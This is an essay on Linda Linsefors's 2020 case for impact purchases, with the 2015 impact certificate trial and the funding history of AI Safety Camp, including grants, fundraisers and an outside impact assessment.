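# Linda Linsefors's case for impact purchases, and the funding of AI Safety Camp

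## Paying for results, and the first trial in 2015

An impact purchase is a payment that a donor makes for a charitable project after it has ended, based on how much good the donor thinks the project did. The idea comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Linda Linsefors is a founder of AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which newcomers work in teams on AI safety projects. In April 2020 she argued on EA's online forum that impact purchases should exist alongside ordinary grants, but within eleven days she had largely changed her mind. She had modelled her proposal on a small trial from 2015, in which two researchers offered $10,000 for good deeds that people had already done.

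With a grant, the applicant describes a plan and a budget, and the grantmaker guesses how the plan will turn out. If the guess is favourable, the grantmaker covers the expected costs before the work starts. Suppose a weekend workshop costs $2,000 to run. A grantmaker who likes the plan pays the organiser $2,000, whether the workshop turns out to be worth $500 to the world or $10,000. An impact purchaser waits until the workshop is over, then offers up to $500 in the first case and up to $10,000 in the second. This makes the purchaser's job easier than the grantmaker's, because it is easier to look at a result than to predict one. But the organiser has to find the initial $2,000 elsewhere and bears the risk that the workshop fails.

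Prizes, like impact purchases, pay for work after it is done. When a reader asked how the two differ, Linsefors (2020), in *The Case for Impact Purchase*, answered that the sponsor of a prize usually fixes the sum in advance and the winner often takes all of it, whereas an impact purchaser sets the sum by how good the project was. She disliked prizes because entrants win by beating each other, which gives an event organiser a reason not to help other organisers. But she admitted to some confusion about whether the difference was real, because people who sell impact also compete for the same buyers' money.

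### Certificates

The 2015 trial bought impact certificates, which record who may claim the good that a project did. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, had proposed them in November 2014. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Certificate of impact* describes their aim as bringing the benefits of prices to charitable work, where prices are usually missing. Whoever does the work issues one certificate for it and can sell all or part of it to buyers, who treat owning a share as equivalent to having done that share of the work. The certificates have no legal backing, so they work only among people who agree to assign credit this way.

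Suppose a volunteer writes a guide, and the volunteer and a donor agree that it did $1,000 worth of good. The donor pays $400 for half of the certificate. Each may now claim $500 worth of good, so the total is still $1,000. The deal makes sense for the volunteer if $400 is worth more to them than their claim to half of the guide's effects, and for the donor if $400 would have bought less than $500 worth of good elsewhere. The volunteer can still sell the remaining half, but can't sell the first half again.

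### The Impact Purchase

In February 2015 Christiano and Katja Grace, of the research site AI Impacts, announced that they would spend $10,000 on certificates over the year, in ten rounds of $1,000. They wanted finished projects with a significant long-term humanitarian impact. Christiano and Grace (2015) chose certificates over grants because market prices coordinate and reward the production of ordinary goods and might do the same for altruism, and because paying for performance after the fact has its own advantages. *Why certificates?* (Christiano and Grace, 2015), on the trial's website, compares the arrangement to a product market, in which the customer buys a car and not a share of the car manufacturer. Somebody still has to pay for a project before there is a result to sell, and *Projections vs. Evaluations* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) acknowledges that for large projects this often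 means a large funder making a prediction after all. As partial answers, Christiano and Grace suggested starting small and scaling up what worked, or having the people doing the work finance it themselves.

A seller filled in a short form and named an asking price. Christiano and Grace defined this price as the least money that would compensate the seller for *undoing* the project's good effects. They chose this definition so that sellers would not have to answer the harder question of how well the buyers would otherwise spend the money. A reader asked whether a donated lottery ticket with a good expected value would still count after it had lost. It would not, because the buyers paid according to their best current estimate of the good a project would accomplish, and a losing ticket would accomplish none.

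The prices were set by an auction designed so that sellers did best by asking their true minimum. A seller's asking price determined whether a sale took place but not the amount paid. Suppose a seller's true minimum is $400. If the auction price is $600, asking $400 brings in $600, while asking $700 brings in nothing. If the auction price is $300, a seller who asks $200 sells the certificate for $100 less than it is worth to them. Sellers therefore gain nothing by overstating or understating their minimum, at least in a single round with a single buyer.

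### Half of a blog post

The first round received eight submissions, including mentoring, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, research comparing caffeine with the stimulant modafinil, and a $100 donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. The buyers set three aside as too hard to evaluate and bought parts of two others. They paid $600 for 50% of one of these, a literature review by Ben Kuhn on donation matching, in which a large donor promises to match what smaller donors give.

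They showed their working in The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015). Effective altruists and related groups moved about $500,000 a year through matching drives. A full understanding of how matching works would improve this by perhaps $6,000 a year. Kuhn's review supplied about one thirtieth of a full understanding, and the benefit would last three years:

$6,000 × 3 ÷ 30 = $600 of extra donations.

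The buyers acknowledged that every input was a guess. In retrospect they thought three years was too short, and using six would have doubled the estimate. They valued the whole post at $600 but paid $600 for half of it, because they used the estimates only to rank projects, while the asking prices and the auction set the price. An error that inflated or shrank all the estimates equally would therefore not have changed what they bought. The resulting price of about $1,200 for the whole post was supposed to show other people what a similar investigation would sell for.

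In *I just sold half of a blog post*, Kuhn first took the sale literally. He wrote that the buyers now owned half of the post's altruistic consequences, so readers should consider it only half as good a deed as before. He later gave a better answer, that the important thing the buyers were getting was an incentive for him to do more work they would want to buy. Their claim to half of the post kept him from selling more than 100% of it, which would have overpaid him and distorted the market. He compared the arrangement to buying a shirt off the rack, where the customer can see the shirt before paying, and a tailor who runs out of cloth has no shirt to sell and bears the loss.

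Readers questioned how a sale affected credit for the work. Jeff Wu still gave Kuhn most of the credit, regardless of the sale. Christiano replied that the buyers didn't expect half of the social credit. They were mostly buying the altruistic impact, which was what would remain if the work had brought its author no skills or recognition, as with an anonymous donation.

If buyers are really paying for the incentive, though, a purchase is worth little unless sellers expect more to follow, as Kuhn acknowledged. With only two buyers, he thought there was "some free money to be had", and the incentive would end if the programme stopped at the end of the year. Another reader, Gina, doubted that the money could motivate people who would only give it to charity, when the buyers would presumably have donated it anyway. In the last comment on the page, Tom Ash asked Kuhn how likely he was to take on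 additional projects because of the sale.

### The other purchases

The first round's remaining $400 went to Oliver Habryka for 3% of his work organising parties around the world for the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction popular with the same community. About 1,300 people attended. The buyers valued each attendance at $15 of extra donations and credited Habryka with a quarter of the total, or roughly $5,000.

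Twelve submissions had arrived by the second deadline, and they led to one purchase, of one seventieth of Ryan Carey and Brayden McLean's founding of EA Melbourne, a local group, for $1,000. In *Impact Purchase: Round 2*, Christiano and Grace (2015) valued the effect of the wider Melbourne community at $100,000 a year for at least five years and attributed a tenth of that to the formal group. That gives $50,000, but they settled on $70,000 after saying that the annual figure was probably too low.

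In the third round other donors joined in, and Christiano and Grace resold some of what they held. The purchases with known prices were these:

| Round | Project | Buyer | Share | Paid | Implied price of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kuhn's literature review | Christiano and Grace | 50% | $600 | $1,200 |
| 1 | Habryka's parties | Christiano and Grace | 3% | $400 | about $13,300 |
| 2 | EA Melbourne | Christiano and Grace | 1/70 | $1,000 | $70,000 |
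| 3 | EA Melbourne | Christiano and Grace | 1/70 | $1,700 | $119,000 |
| 3 | EA Melbourne | Owen Cotton-Barratt | 0.4% | $200 | $50,000 |
| 3 | Habryka's parties | Larks (a forum user) | 9.9% | $1,000 | about $10,100 |
| 3 | Kuhn's literature review | Owen Cotton-Barratt | 1/3 | $400 | $1,200 |

In round three, buyers with access to the same description of EA Melbourne paid rates for it that differed by more than a factor of two. Prices can coordinate altruists only if they reflect value, and in a market this thin they mostly reflected who happened to be bidding. Kuhn's review held its price on resale, but a single resale is weak evidence.

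The payment could also have done little to bring about the Melbourne work, which Carey and McLean did in 2013, two years before the trial. Christiano and Grace had said at the start that they expected to pay for things that would have happened anyway. A reader later suggested that if the scheme makes each project only 10% more likely, a buyer should pay 10% of the project's value. Christiano, in the discussion under *Final Round of the Impact Purchase* (2015), answered only, "I disagree with your use of 'should.'" The reader had a point about those first purchases, since a donor who cared only about the good caused by each payment was overpaying. The case for paying the full price has to rest on future work, because a seller who expects a tenth of a project's value will take on only very cheap projects. The two Melbourne sellers' plans for the money sound like uses for a small grant. One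 wanted some financial stability while studying machine learning, and the other would put the money into the effective altruism community in San Francisco.

Shared credit was the hardest problem. Under the "undoing" rule, if several people had each saved a student group from collapse at some point, each could ask for the full value of everything the group did afterwards. The buyers at first declined collaborative projects, but then found that almost everything was collaborative to some degree. From the second round, they let people sell their own contributions to joint projects and valued those contributions cautiously.

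Paying each person for the difference they made does not solve the problem, as an example from the discussion of the second round shows. Two people can each put one unit of effort into a joint project whose value is the square of the total effort. Together they produce 4, and either one alone would produce 1, so each person's marginal contribution is 3. Each could instead do something else worth 2.5. A funder who pays for marginal contributions offers each of them 3, so both join the project and produce 4 instead of the 5 they could have produced separately. The funder has also promised 6 for something worth 4. The organisers' solution was to treat closely dependent contributions as one project and let the contributors negotiate the split, as business partners would.

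### The end of the trial

Christiano and Grace completed five rounds in the original format and wrote them up together in *Rounds 1 – 5* (2015). By then they had distributed $5,000, half of the budget. Late in the year they announced that they would spend the other $5,000 in one simplified round, with a deadline of 20 December. Sellers would submit a price and a sentence about what they had done, and haggling might follow.

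The organisers had dropped the honest-pricing auction. As Christiano explained in *Final Round of the Impact Purchase* (2015), it had made the process much more burdensome for both sides. Its guarantee of honest pricing had also never really held with repeated rounds and several buyers. Once the organisers publish sale prices, for example, selling at a low price in one round can cost the seller money in the next, so it may be better to hold out for a higher price. New applicants had also become scarce.

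The trial did not continue into 2016, and no evaluation of it explains why. Linsefors later asked Christiano, who cited "a lack of time, and a desire to focus on my core projects". Linsefors published this line from Christiano's email, with permission, in a comment on 25 April 2020.

There is no reason to doubt this explanation, but the shortage of time was partly due to the method. After the first round, the organisers reported that it was hard to evaluate projects accurately and still work fast enough to justify the effort, given how little they were spending. They expected this to improve with practice and with earlier valuations to compare against. Each round had a budget of $1,000, and two people with other jobs were estimating party attendance and the half-life of a blog post to allocate a few hundred dollars at a time. A larger budget would have meant less work per dollar, but nobody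 tested whether that would have been enough to make the method worthwhile. Christiano added in the same email that he would support other people's attempts and hoped this one would not discourage anyone.

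## Linsefors's argument of April 2020 and her change of mind

Linsefors came to impact purchases hoping to sell. She had finished a doctorate in physics in 2016, discovered AI safety the same year, and now organised events for people in that field. In 2019 she ran the Technical AI Safety Unconference (TAISU), a meeting whose participants set the programme, and the Learning-by-doing AI Safety Research workshop (LAISR). She did not need a fee then because she lived at the EA Hotel, a residence for people working on altruistic projects, and could hold events there. She had moved out by April 2020 and now needed one. She planned to run TAISU again but not LAISR, because most of LAISR's participants were students who could pay little. Her post uses these two events as examples and does not discuss the funding of AI Safety Camp.

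### The case for paying later

Linsefors's main complaint about grants was the wait. She typically began work within a few weeks of having a plan, and sometimes a month before she had one. Grantmakers wanted the plan first, the next application round might be a few months away, and the decision would take about two months more. Writing a plan for a funder also didn't motivate her, but writing an event invitation did. She settled the dates, venue and cost for the announcement and worked out the rest afterwards. If funders bought finished work, she could keep working this way and apply once the work was done. She later added the example of Justin Shovelain, who told her he would probably have worked more on the coronavirus early on if he had seen a way to get paid for it.

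She expected funders to benefit too, because judging results would save them time that they could spend on more careful evaluation or more feedback for applicants. She had never evaluated grants herself, though, and the organisers of the 2015 trial had found that even finished projects took a long time to value. When Linsefors wrote her post, she had seen only the trial's inactive website and did not know why it had ended.

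She offered two reasons to pay for work that the money could not have caused. The first is to empower people with a track record. Somebody who has just done something valuable will probably do so again, so donors can give them money with no strings attached. The second is to encourage future work by leading people to expect payment. She thought donors should be clear about which of these they wanted. Donors who want to empower people may look mainly at who those people are and what they will do next. To encourage a certain kind of work, donors have to buy it consistently, so that sellers can predict what will sell. If the payments are erratic, she argued, people who live on them will save the money instead of spending it on their next project.

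Linsefors still wanted grants for projects that need money at the start, and for people who have the money but can't afford to lose it.

Many people had told Linsefors that grant applications provide good feedback and keep applicants from wasting time on bad projects. She had learned almost nothing from hers, apart from what to avoid when writing one. Funders had turned her down for lacking a budget, when she did not yet know her living costs, and for needing only 5,000 when the minimum grant was 10,000. They had also turned her down because a project involved the EA Hotel, and she wrote that no grantmaker ever made up its mind about the hotel. The funders did not evaluate the project itself in any of these cases. She allowed that other people's experience might be very different, but Gavin Taylor, a researcher who commented on the post, had also found that almost no academic or EA funder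 gave useful feedback.

Another worry was that people would take on harmful projects if they did not first have to convince a central grantmaker. Linsefors replied that people in EA already did a lot without central oversight. She agreed that buyers should refuse projects that had carried a large risk of harm. The designers of later impact markets had to address this issue again.

### The odds of a sale

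Three days after her post, Chris Leong (2020) raised two problems in *Making Impact Purchases Viable*: there are far more sellers than buyers, and many sellers would have done their projects anyway. Leong remembered an earlier impact purchase in which many people had competed for very little money.

Some arithmetic shows how serious the shortage of buyers is. Suppose an organiser puts $5,000 worth of time and money into a workshop that has an 80% chance of success, and buyers pay only for successes. To break even on average, the organiser needs a price of

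$5,000 ÷ (0.8 × the chance that a successful project sells).

The price is about $6,900 if buyers take 90% of the successes and $62,500 if they take 10%. In the second round of the 2015 trial, twelve submissions led to one purchase, and at that rate the price would be $75,000. Organisers who can't easily absorb a loss would need even more. A workshop that cost $5,000 could well be worth $6,900 to a buyer, but few would be worth $62,500.

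The odds of finding a buyer also affect who takes part. Suppose a successful workshop sells for $10,000. If buyers take 90% of the successes, the organiser can expect $7,200, which more than covers the $5,000 cost. If they take 10%, the organiser can expect only $800, so only people willing to lose $4,200 for the cause will go ahead. Anyone willing to lose $5,000 would have gone ahead with no buyers at all. The scheme therefore changes the decisions only of people whose limit lies between those two amounts, and much of its money goes to people who would have run the workshop anyway.

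Leong thought that even a 90% chance of payment after a success would put off many people, and suggested improving the odds by limiting who could sell. A buyer could consider only AI safety projects, or only work by Harvard graduates or people who had attended an AI safety camp. The group's organisers could tell members about the scheme in advance, so that it could influence what they did. A cut-off date would exclude work finished before the announcement. Leong accepted that such limits would shut out a lot of talent, but thought it might be better to motivate a few talented people a lot than many people a little.

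Aaron Gertler, another commenter, pictured a mature market in which so many people bought impact that sellers could count on finding a customer, as most producers can. Leong thought this too far off to help much in getting a first scheme to work.

Linsefors agreed that impact purchases would often pay for work that would have happened anyway, but this was "not a crux" for her. She now thought the main argument for them was that people who had done good in the past would probably use the money to do more. Leong had anticipated this and suggested that, if that was the aim, funders should design something that targeted it more narrowly. For example, a small project done extremely well might do as much good as a large one done badly, but the small one is better evidence of ability. Linsefors answered that the able person could do more small projects and sell those too. She thought funders who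 tried to adjust for such things would usually get it wrong.

Leong had the stronger argument. If the purpose is to support people who will do good work later, the value of their last project is only one piece of evidence about them, and a funder has no particular reason to pay them that amount. Linsefors had pointed out in her post that empowering people and encouraging work call for different schemes. She had already moved some way towards funding people directly by basing her case on empowering them.

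### Living from sale to sale

A commenter called Khorton worried about how the payments would affect motivation. Khorton's self-described "very rusty" recollection of the psychology was that occasional rewards work better than systematic ones, which can undermine people's own reasons for helping. If a buyer pays £10 for a project with a small impact, £100 for a medium one and £1,000 for a large one, someone might spend 400 hours on a project, think it has done a great deal of good, and receive £10. Khorton thought this person might be better off with no payment and no judgement, or with an unexpected thank-you note with £10 inside.

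Linsefors said she would find such a low payment discouraging if she trusted the buyer's judgement, but would rather know, so that she could do something better next time. She cared most about whether she could afford to keep doing the work. She thought that funders who liked a project, but not enough to pay a living wage for it, should say so. She considered it exploitative to encourage people to carry on in a situation they could not sustain.

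When Leong warned that low valuations could leave sellers bitter, Linsefors replied that people in EA already had reason to be. At an EA conference in 2016, almost everyone she talked to encouraged her to retrain for AI safety. She was running out of savings and asked for money to get through the transition. Most people found the request strange, and some answered that this was not how things were done. She concluded at the time that these people saw it as no loss for her to use up her time and savings. Her parents later helped her. She complained that nobody could tell her why they wouldn't fund her, though she did not insist that they should have.

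Khorton replied that it also seemed exploitative to refuse to pay somebody whose good idea had failed through no fault of their own. Linsefors disagreed, as long as the person knew about the risk from the start. Khorton also argued that people who do this work for a living should have a salary, benefits and severance pay, because going from project to project makes it hard to focus on impact. On 19 April, five days after her post, Linsefors wrote that she had been about to argue with this. "But actually I think you are right," she added. She suggested that funders could perhaps hire people whose past work they liked and let them follow their own judgement.

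Taylor gave a reason for funders to prefer this too. He wrote that freelance consultants can reasonably double their rate because they typically have paid work for only half their time, then charge another 50–100% on top to make up for their lack of benefits. Together these come to three or four times an employee's rate. For people who live on impact purchases to earn as much as employees, a funder has to pay a similar premium, and Taylor thought this was a poor use of money if the person could be employed instead.

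### Rare successes

Another commenter, Halffull, suspected that a few projects do most of the good. If so, a buyer with a limited budget would find it hard to decide how to divide the money. Suppose the buyer has $100,000 for a hundred events, 99 of them worth $1,000 each and one worth $1 million. If the buyer pays in proportion to value, the organiser of the exceptional event gets about $91,000 and the others get $91 each. The buyer could instead buy only 5% of the exceptional event, for $50,000, and have about $500 left for each of the others. Or the buyer could pay every organiser $1,000 because all the events looked equally promising beforehand, but that would be paying for prospects, as a grantmaker does.

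Linsefors asked why a funder with limited money should give the low-impact projects anything. She did not want to encourage them, and thought people should drop them for something better. She also doubted that events followed this pattern. Halffull thought perhaps one AI safety event in 50,000 would have a very high impact, for example by introducing two researchers who went on to do great things. Linsefors answered that about 50 events would be enough for every AI safety researcher to meet every other. If one important introduction took 50,000 events, she said, organisers should give up on events or find a better way to run them. Halffull agreed that the early events do most of the networking, but said later ones could still be worth running for their small chance of an enormous result.

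By 25 April she had partly changed her mind. She still thought that events for networking and sharing information brought steady, incremental benefits, because people in a small field would eventually meet anyway and events made that happen sooner. But events that helped people choose a career or come up with new ideas seemed to depend on rare successes, and she noticed that she was less interested in running those. She also accepted that if the projects with the highest expected impact usually fail, as Halffull argued, then funders should reward expected success, and an ordinary impact purchase is probably a bad idea.

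### Money at the start

Several readers suggested ways to pay people sooner while still paying for results. Gordon Worley suggested that a funder might pay 20% of a project's value during the work and the other 80% on completion. Linsefors thought this would suit few applicants. When an event took only her own time, she could risk earning nothing. When she had to pay for travel or a venue, 20% was probably not enough. Having to wait for a committee to approve the 20% would also remove the flexibility she wanted. She preferred an initial grant that covered unavoidable costs, from nothing to 90%, with a bonus for success. Anyone who asked for nothing at the start would be approved automatically.

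A commenter called Sanjay could not see why people were excited about impact purchases when investors could solve the problem. Sanjay proposed that a donor agree in advance to pay if a project achieves a stated outcome, such as employment at least 15% higher than in a control group, and put the money in escrow. An investor covers the project's costs. If the project achieves the outcome, the escrow money repays the investor with a bonus. If it doesn't, the donor gets the money back and the investor takes the loss. For the $5,000 workshop with an 80% chance of success, the donor would have to set aside at least $6,250. Without guaranteed payment for success, the price would have to be at least $6,900 if buyers paid for 90% of successes, and $62,500 if they paid for 10%.

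Linsefors replied that her post had already answered Sanjay's questions about how people would live and why anyone would buy. Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, thought the two ideas were compatible, because the prospect of an impact purchase could lead even investors with no altruistic motive to fund altruistic projects. But the donor, investor and organiser all have to agree before the work starts, and they have to be able to define the outcome in advance. Sanjay conceded that an impact purchase might have some value for one person working alone, which was the kind of seller Linsefors had in mind.

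### Funding people

Linsefors announced her change of mind in the comments on 25 April 2020. She really wanted "some sort of trust based funding". She thought that once people had proved themselves through good work, funders should give them money and ask no questions.

She still saw an attraction in impact purchases. She wrote that giving away money means giving away power, and that a buyer who pays for X amount of good hands over X amount of trust. Someone who only wanted the money and did not share the buyer's goals would still have to do good worth as much as the payment. Salaries and unconditional gifts lack this protection, because a funder can pay for a year and get nothing.

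But Khorton had convinced her that people who lived from one sale to the next would find it hard to focus on impact. She compared them to academics, who must keep publishing to keep their careers. Halffull's point about risky projects also counted against the idea. Investors could in theory fund many risky projects and recover their money from the few great successes, but she doubted that such investors would appear. If they did, an organiser would have to persuade one before starting, and she could not see how that differed from applying for a grant.

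The alternatives she listed were mostly familiar. People could look for a job with a lot of autonomy, or found an organisation, since organisations usually raise money on their track record rather than a detailed plan. Funders could create a "trusted person" job for anyone whose work they wanted to continue. Individual donors could support people through sites such as Patreon, though too few did so for anyone to make a living that way.

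### The grant application

When a reader asked about Part 2 on 26 June 2020, Linsefors said that she was less enthusiastic about impact purchases and now thought it best to sponsor people rather than projects. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes many small grants for AI safety work, had told her that applicants could get a grant with a track record and a vague plan to do more of the same. She had applied and would wait for the result before writing Part 2. A grant would prove that funding without a clear plan was possible, and what she concluded from a rejection would depend on the feedback.

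Neither the result nor a Part 2 has turned up. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) payout report lists twelve grantees. Taylor is among them, with $30,000 for a study of a possible antiviral technique, but Linsefors is not. Her name is also missing from the grant lists in the fund's *November 2020* (2020) and *May 2021* (2021) reports, though the latter includes $85,000 for AI Safety Camp. Her absence does not prove that the fund rejected her, because the fund made some grants anonymously and could refer applicants to private donors who published no reports. Linsefors's forum profile lists no second part among her posts from May 2021 to March 2025.

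The fund did give weight to track records. Oliver Habryka, one of the sellers in the 2015 trial, was now one of its managers. In the September report, he treated a $60,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, mostly as a renewal, citing the quality of Miles's earlier videos and the growth of their audience. However, Adam Gleave, another manager, wrote in a public question session in December 2020 that all grantees had to submit reports on how they had spent the money.

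Linsefors took part in that session but did not report a result of her own. She asked what share of AI safety applicants the fund accepted, and Jonas Vollmer, the head of EA Funds, put its overall acceptance rate at roughly 15–30%, excluding obvious rejections. He first estimated that an application for a well-developed project should take 30 to 60 minutes. Linsefors found this surprisingly short, and he later revised it to between one and four hours. Habryka was keener on retroactive funding than she was by then. Asked how he would spend a billion dollars if he had it, he imagined using about $100 million to reward people who had done a lot of good. He called impact certificates his favourite way of doing so, though he considered a working market for them "a big if".

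The fund later removed one of the delays that Linsefors had complained about by switching from rounds to rolling applications, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021*. The fund has since closed (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*). Its successor offers fast, early-stage funding for people and projects, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*.

Linsefors still supported judging people by their finished work. In April 2021 a commenter suggested that funders could pay a living wage through grants and add a large bonus for projects that turned out well. Linsefors answered that this would bring back all the drawbacks of grants. She argued that funders need some evidence before they pay anyone, and that many people, including her, would rather provide it by doing the work than by arguing for it in an application. By March 2023 she had grown more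 distrustful of central funders. In *Linda Linsefors's Quick takes*, Linsefors (2023) urged donors not to give to EA Funds, because doing so concentrated power. She wrote that they should instead choose projects themselves, give to a local or national group, enter a donation lottery, or let someone they personally trusted decide.

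## AI Safety Camp's funding from 2018 to 2026

AI Safety Camp is a harder test of Linsefors's idea than the events she used as examples in 2020. Since its first edition in 2018, the camp has had to raise money for each new edition while alumni of earlier ones moved into AI safety jobs. Some donors gave because of past editions' results, while some funders declined because of their expectations for the next one.

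### Early grants

Linsefors started the camp but did not organise every edition. Lucius Bushnaq, an alumnus who later talked to her about the early days, said that most people had told the organisers an AI safety training programme was unnecessary.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report includes a $25,000 grant for the third edition of AI Safety Camp, in which teams worked online for several weeks and then met for nine days near Madrid. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, had heard good things from participants but wasn't sure that past camps had produced significant results. He also worried about conflict at a residential event, and about a mediocre camp becoming the centre of AI safety in Europe. He recommended the grant anyway because the cost was small compared with the likely benefit. When the fund next supported the camp, he was less sure, because he had seen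 little evidence about the last two editions and suspected that participants got too little mentoring.

Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of AI Safety Camp, later told donors that the third and fourth editions were probably the worst. He was burned out during the third, and the pandemic forced the organisers to move the fourth online at short notice. Both ran on very little money. In 2021 the camp received $85,000 from the LTFF and $35,000 from another funder.

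By then the Long-Term Future Fund considered itself the camp's most central and reliable funder, so Habryka looked more closely. He surveyed some alumni and spoke to several who had since done promising work. Some reported large benefits, and the least positive thought the camp had been slightly less useful than what they would have done instead. Habryka still saw little improvement in the mentoring, but he now thought the field needed more programmes of this kind. He used past results much as Linsefors wanted funders to, but to predict how the next edition would do rather than to set a price for the last. In the same report Evan Hubinger, a guest manager, argued for giving researchers with a strong record "a sort of tenure", a security the camp never had, so that they could work on ideas the fund did not find compelling.

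### The unpaid edition

Some of the camp's grants had come from money made at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The organisers froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors claimed the money back. In early 2023 they asked Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, to replace the FTX money, and it declined. That June they froze a year's salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator had to leave. The camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaking process funded largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but could spend it only on participants' stipends. Linsefors and Ellen decided to run the ninth edition as volunteers.

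The ninth edition began in January 2024 with 130 participants in 26 projects. On 24 January, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) wrote in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they had no savings left for another edition and would not run a tenth without funding. One private donor had given €5,000. Five others had pledged $7,000 on Manifund, a charitable fundraising website, but they would get it back unless the total reached $28,000. The organisers' cheapest budget for a full edition was $58,000, which would pay two organisers $7,000 a month for four months and leave $2,000 for software. A better-staffed edition with stipends would cost $313,000.

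The fundraiser also asked for the organisers' salaries for the edition already under way. After that edition finished, one of them wrote that they had still earned nothing from it and that "Backpay would be reasonable" to keep up their personal savings. At their own rate, two people working for four months would have earned $56,000. Back pay would have been retroactive funding but not an impact purchase, because it depends on how long people worked and not on how much good they did.

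The organisers got Manifund to extend the deadline by two weeks, and donors there eventually gave $65,500. AI Safety Camp lists this as money for running the tenth edition, along with $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in SFF's early "speculation" grants. The $103,000 total was enough for a low-budget edition, and in mid-2024 Ellen thanked AI Safety Camp's donors for getting the organisers "out of a pickle". SFF made no main grant, saying that about 100 projects had applied and that money was tighter across the field.

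### Arb's assessment

An impact purchaser would have needed an estimate of what the camp had achieved. The organisers had paid $10,000 for one from Arb Research, a consultancy whose directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were camp alumni with friends in the community. Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, did the investigation, and the directors and organisers could comment before publication. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to count the people who would not have become AI safety researchers without the camp.

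Arb surveyed participants from every edition, and about a tenth of them (24 people) replied. Four called the camp pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. These shares are probably too high, because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer such surveys. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

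To avoid this problem, Arb also traced the careers of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Of these, 21 had published something on AI or AI safety after the camp and nothing before it, not counting work from their camp project. Some already had research experience in AI or a related field. Leaving them out reduced the number to 8, or 7.9%, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. Holton settled on a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence, and assumed 100 participants a year. The cost per new researcher then depends on the camp's budget:

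| Yearly budget | If 10% become researchers | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Arb's headline figure of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the two middle estimates. It compares well with the LTFF's grants to people learning AI safety research, which averaged $53,000 a year, but Holton warned that the camp generally reaches people at an earlier stage.

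This calculation uses the budgets the organisers were proposing for future editions but the success rate from three past editions, so the table does not show what the eight researchers actually cost. The result also depends heavily on how many careers the camp changed. At the survey's most pessimistic rate of 1.6%, each new researcher would cost between about $37,000 and $187,000.

Arb didn't try to judge how good the new researchers' work was. Thomas Kwa, a critic of the camp, argued that a few researchers produce most of the value, so Arb should have estimated the value of the research instead of counting researchers. Linsefors agreed that rare successes mattered. She said the camp had some very successful alumni, but that it was hard to tell whether they would have succeeded without it. She had asked Arb to interview them for a second report.

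Ryan Kidd, of the research training programme MATS, thought the count missed another benefit, that of speeding up people who might have entered the field anyway. MATS believes that much of its own value comes from this. Several of the camp's alumni described the same effect. JJ Hepburn, for example, thought the camp had brought forward his full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months. A buyer of the camp's results would also have to put a price on this effect.

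Later grants to projects that began at the camp are another sign of value, though they show only that funders expected good work. AI Safety Camp put these grants at $1.4 million in its fundraiser for the eleventh edition, but about $900,000 of that went to two projects. One of them, on policy for high-risk AI, began at the eighth edition and received $594,000, including $200,000 from Open Philanthropy. This fits the pattern Halffull had described to Linsefors in 2020, in which a few projects produce most of the value.

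### Why Habryka said no

Habryka had already turned the camp down for the LTFF. In a comment reproduced below the appeal by Remmelt and Linsefors, he said he still felt "pretty good" about the fund's past grants to it. But the camp was relying more on research leads, who propose a project and then recruit and direct a team. He looked at the leads and teams for what he thought was the 2023 edition, and only a small fraction excited him. He considered funding just those teams, then recommended against a grant. The leads seemed much worse to him than in earlier years, so he did not want to rely on the camp's record the way he thought Arb had.

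Arb and Habryka were looking at different editions. A buyer of past results and a grantmaker funding the next edition can agree on every fact and still make opposite decisions. Suppose an edition costs $60,000 and a donor values each new researcher at $20,000. If a past edition produced eight, it was worth $160,000, and a buyer could reasonably pay well over its cost. If weaker leads mean that the next edition will produce only two, it will be worth $40,000, and a grantmaker should turn it down.

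This works only if the buyer is paying for the past edition. If the buyer mainly hopes, as Linsefors came to, that the sellers will use the money to do more good, the quality of the next edition matters too, because organisers without savings would probably have spent much of the money on running another camp. In that case, Habryka's doubts count against the purchase.

Habryka could also have been wrong about the new leads. The eighth edition, in 2023, produced the policy project that later raised $594,000. But one success is consistent with his view, since he had liked a few of the teams.

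Linsefors defended the new format in the discussion of the appeal. MATS and similar programmes take a few well-known mentors and highly selected participants, which limits their size. The camp accepted less experienced leads and required them to write a plan and take an active part in the work. She argued that this let it reach people whom selective programmes missed, some of whom later got into MATS. She accepted any project in her stream that had a reasonable plan, a plausible way of reducing AI risk and no large danger of harm. She said participants were adults who could decide for themselves which projects deserved their time. One person from the previous edition had regretted joining.

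Kwa thought there was at least a 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining. He noted that only two of the papers the camp listed were from 2022 or later, and that neither had appeared at a top conference. The alumnus who had given the €5,000 replied that the list had only eight papers, so the rate had hardly fallen. Linsefors said that most of the camp's value came from what people learned, and that alumni had published many papers that weren't on the list.

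### Other explanations

During the fundraiser for the eleventh edition, Habryka now gave Ellen himself as his main reason for not supporting the camp. Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, and he selected projects that aimed to stop or restrict AI development. Habryka thought that stopping AI was a reasonable aim, but found Ellen's arguments incomprehensible and overconfident. He said he might otherwise have filled the funding gap himself. He had also heard several people hesitate to join the camp because of Ellen.

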